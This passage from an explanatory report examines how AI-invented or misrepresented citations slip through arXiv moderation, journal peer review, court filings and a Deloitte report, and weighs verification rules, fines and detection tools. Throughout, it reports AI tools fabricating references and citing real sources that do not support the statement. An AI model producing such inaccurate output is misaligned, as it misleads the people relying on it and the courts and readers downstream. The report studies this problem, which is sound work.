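Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many invented references get through later checks. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check references and probably rejected the papers containing the rest for other reasons. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into peer-reviewed journals, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. If three people each had an independent chance to catch each reference, this would mean that each person caught only about 5% (0.95³ ≈ 0.86).

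The journals may be somewhat better at removing fake citations than this figure implies, because the sample leaves out preprints that journals rejected. It may also include real but obscure works that are missing from the databases, and nobody would have had a reason to remove those.

No study of published papers can show how many invented references their authors caught before publication. Suppose that 20% of the references an AI suggests are invented, and that 0.4% of the references in published papers are invented. Authors could have taken 2% of their references from AI and caught none of the invented ones (0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004), or taken 10% from AI and caught 80% of the invented ones (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.004).

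Nobody can calculate a failure rate for court filings, because the number of filings that contain AI-made references is unknown. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October. Lee, a barrister, told the Guardian that these might be the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower courts don't publish their decisions. Charlotin, however, told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

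### Real references that don't support the statement

A database search can usually prove that a reference is invented, leaving little room for dispute. If the source is real, the author can still defend a generous interpretation of it.

Both kinds of dispute arose in the CPS case. The two sides quickly agreed that *R v J* did not exist. The prosecutor then said that the intended reference was *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009, and the boy's lawyers replied that it did not contain the legal principles in question. The court considered only whether the principles were wrong in law, and did not have to decide whether *R v JTB* supported them.

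Deloitte's report similarly cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under a false title, to support a point about designing software in separate modules. According to the journalist's query to the department, the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality". The opening of Tadros and Karp's news story mentions the nonexistent references and a made-up court quotation, but not the Carney citation.

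The public record undercounts citations of real sources that don't support the statement. Charlotin's database does include real cases that were misrepresented, and its entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists seven, alongside ten invented ones. But all the prevalence studies test whether a reference exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Audits of AI output usually find unsupported statements more often than links to pages that don't exist, so unsupported statements may well be more common than invented references in published documents too.

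### Who finds the errors

Opposing lawyers found the errors in *Leiske v. Kidd* and the CPS case, an outside academic found Deloitte's, and a company that sells detection software found those at NeurIPS. Errors that colleagues catch privately never become published cases, so this pattern doesn't show that outsiders are better at checking.

Most of these outsiders had a strong reason to check the citations. A lawyer gains from discrediting the other side's brief, and GPTZero gains publicity for its product. Rudge had specialist knowledge that made the false references stand out.

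The people who missed the errors often knew enough to catch them but had limited reason or time to check. Sakai and colleagues point out that conference reviewers assess many papers, some on unfamiliar topics, and can have their own submissions rejected if their reviews are late. In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer received a brief from two colleagues at the last minute, and the court later found that it cited invented authorities. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the two colleagues, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

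### Whether rules and penalties help

Courts are increasingly explicit about the duty to check citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new rule in one southern US state that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". In June 2025, a senior English judge warned that lawyers who misuse AI could face sanctions ranging from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

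The CPS, Deloitte and the Delaware firm all had written policies, so having a policy isn't sufficient. But these three cases don't show that policies are useless, because cases in which a policy worked would not become public.

Small fines alone may do little to make lawyers check citations. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes a lawyer five hours, worth $300 each, or $1,500 in total. The threat of a $2,500 fine then makes the check worthwhile only if a lawyer who skips it has at least a 60% chance of being fined. For a $39,000 payment, a chance of about 4% is enough. Lawyers also risk their reputations and their clients' cases, which may matter more to them than the fine.

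The best sign of improvement is the fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts. A decline in AI use probably doesn't explain it, since Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer used AI, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Fear of sanctions may have helped too, but we can't tell from the counts how much each contributed. A better test would compare the rate of invented citations per filing in courts with and without a verification rule, before and after the rule took effect.

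Ansari wants conferences to automatically check the references in every research paper submitted. Sakai and colleagues recommend giving authors tools to check their references before they submit, and advise against immediately punishing them for a nonexistent one. In their study, simple database matching flagged 2,950 papers, but only 295 of these contained an invented reference, which suggests that people would still have to do much of the checking. Of the papers with just one flagged reference, 5% contained an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

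Even a perfect test of whether references exist would not detect that a real source had been misrepresented. It would not have flagged the cases in the corrected Delaware brief, because they were real.
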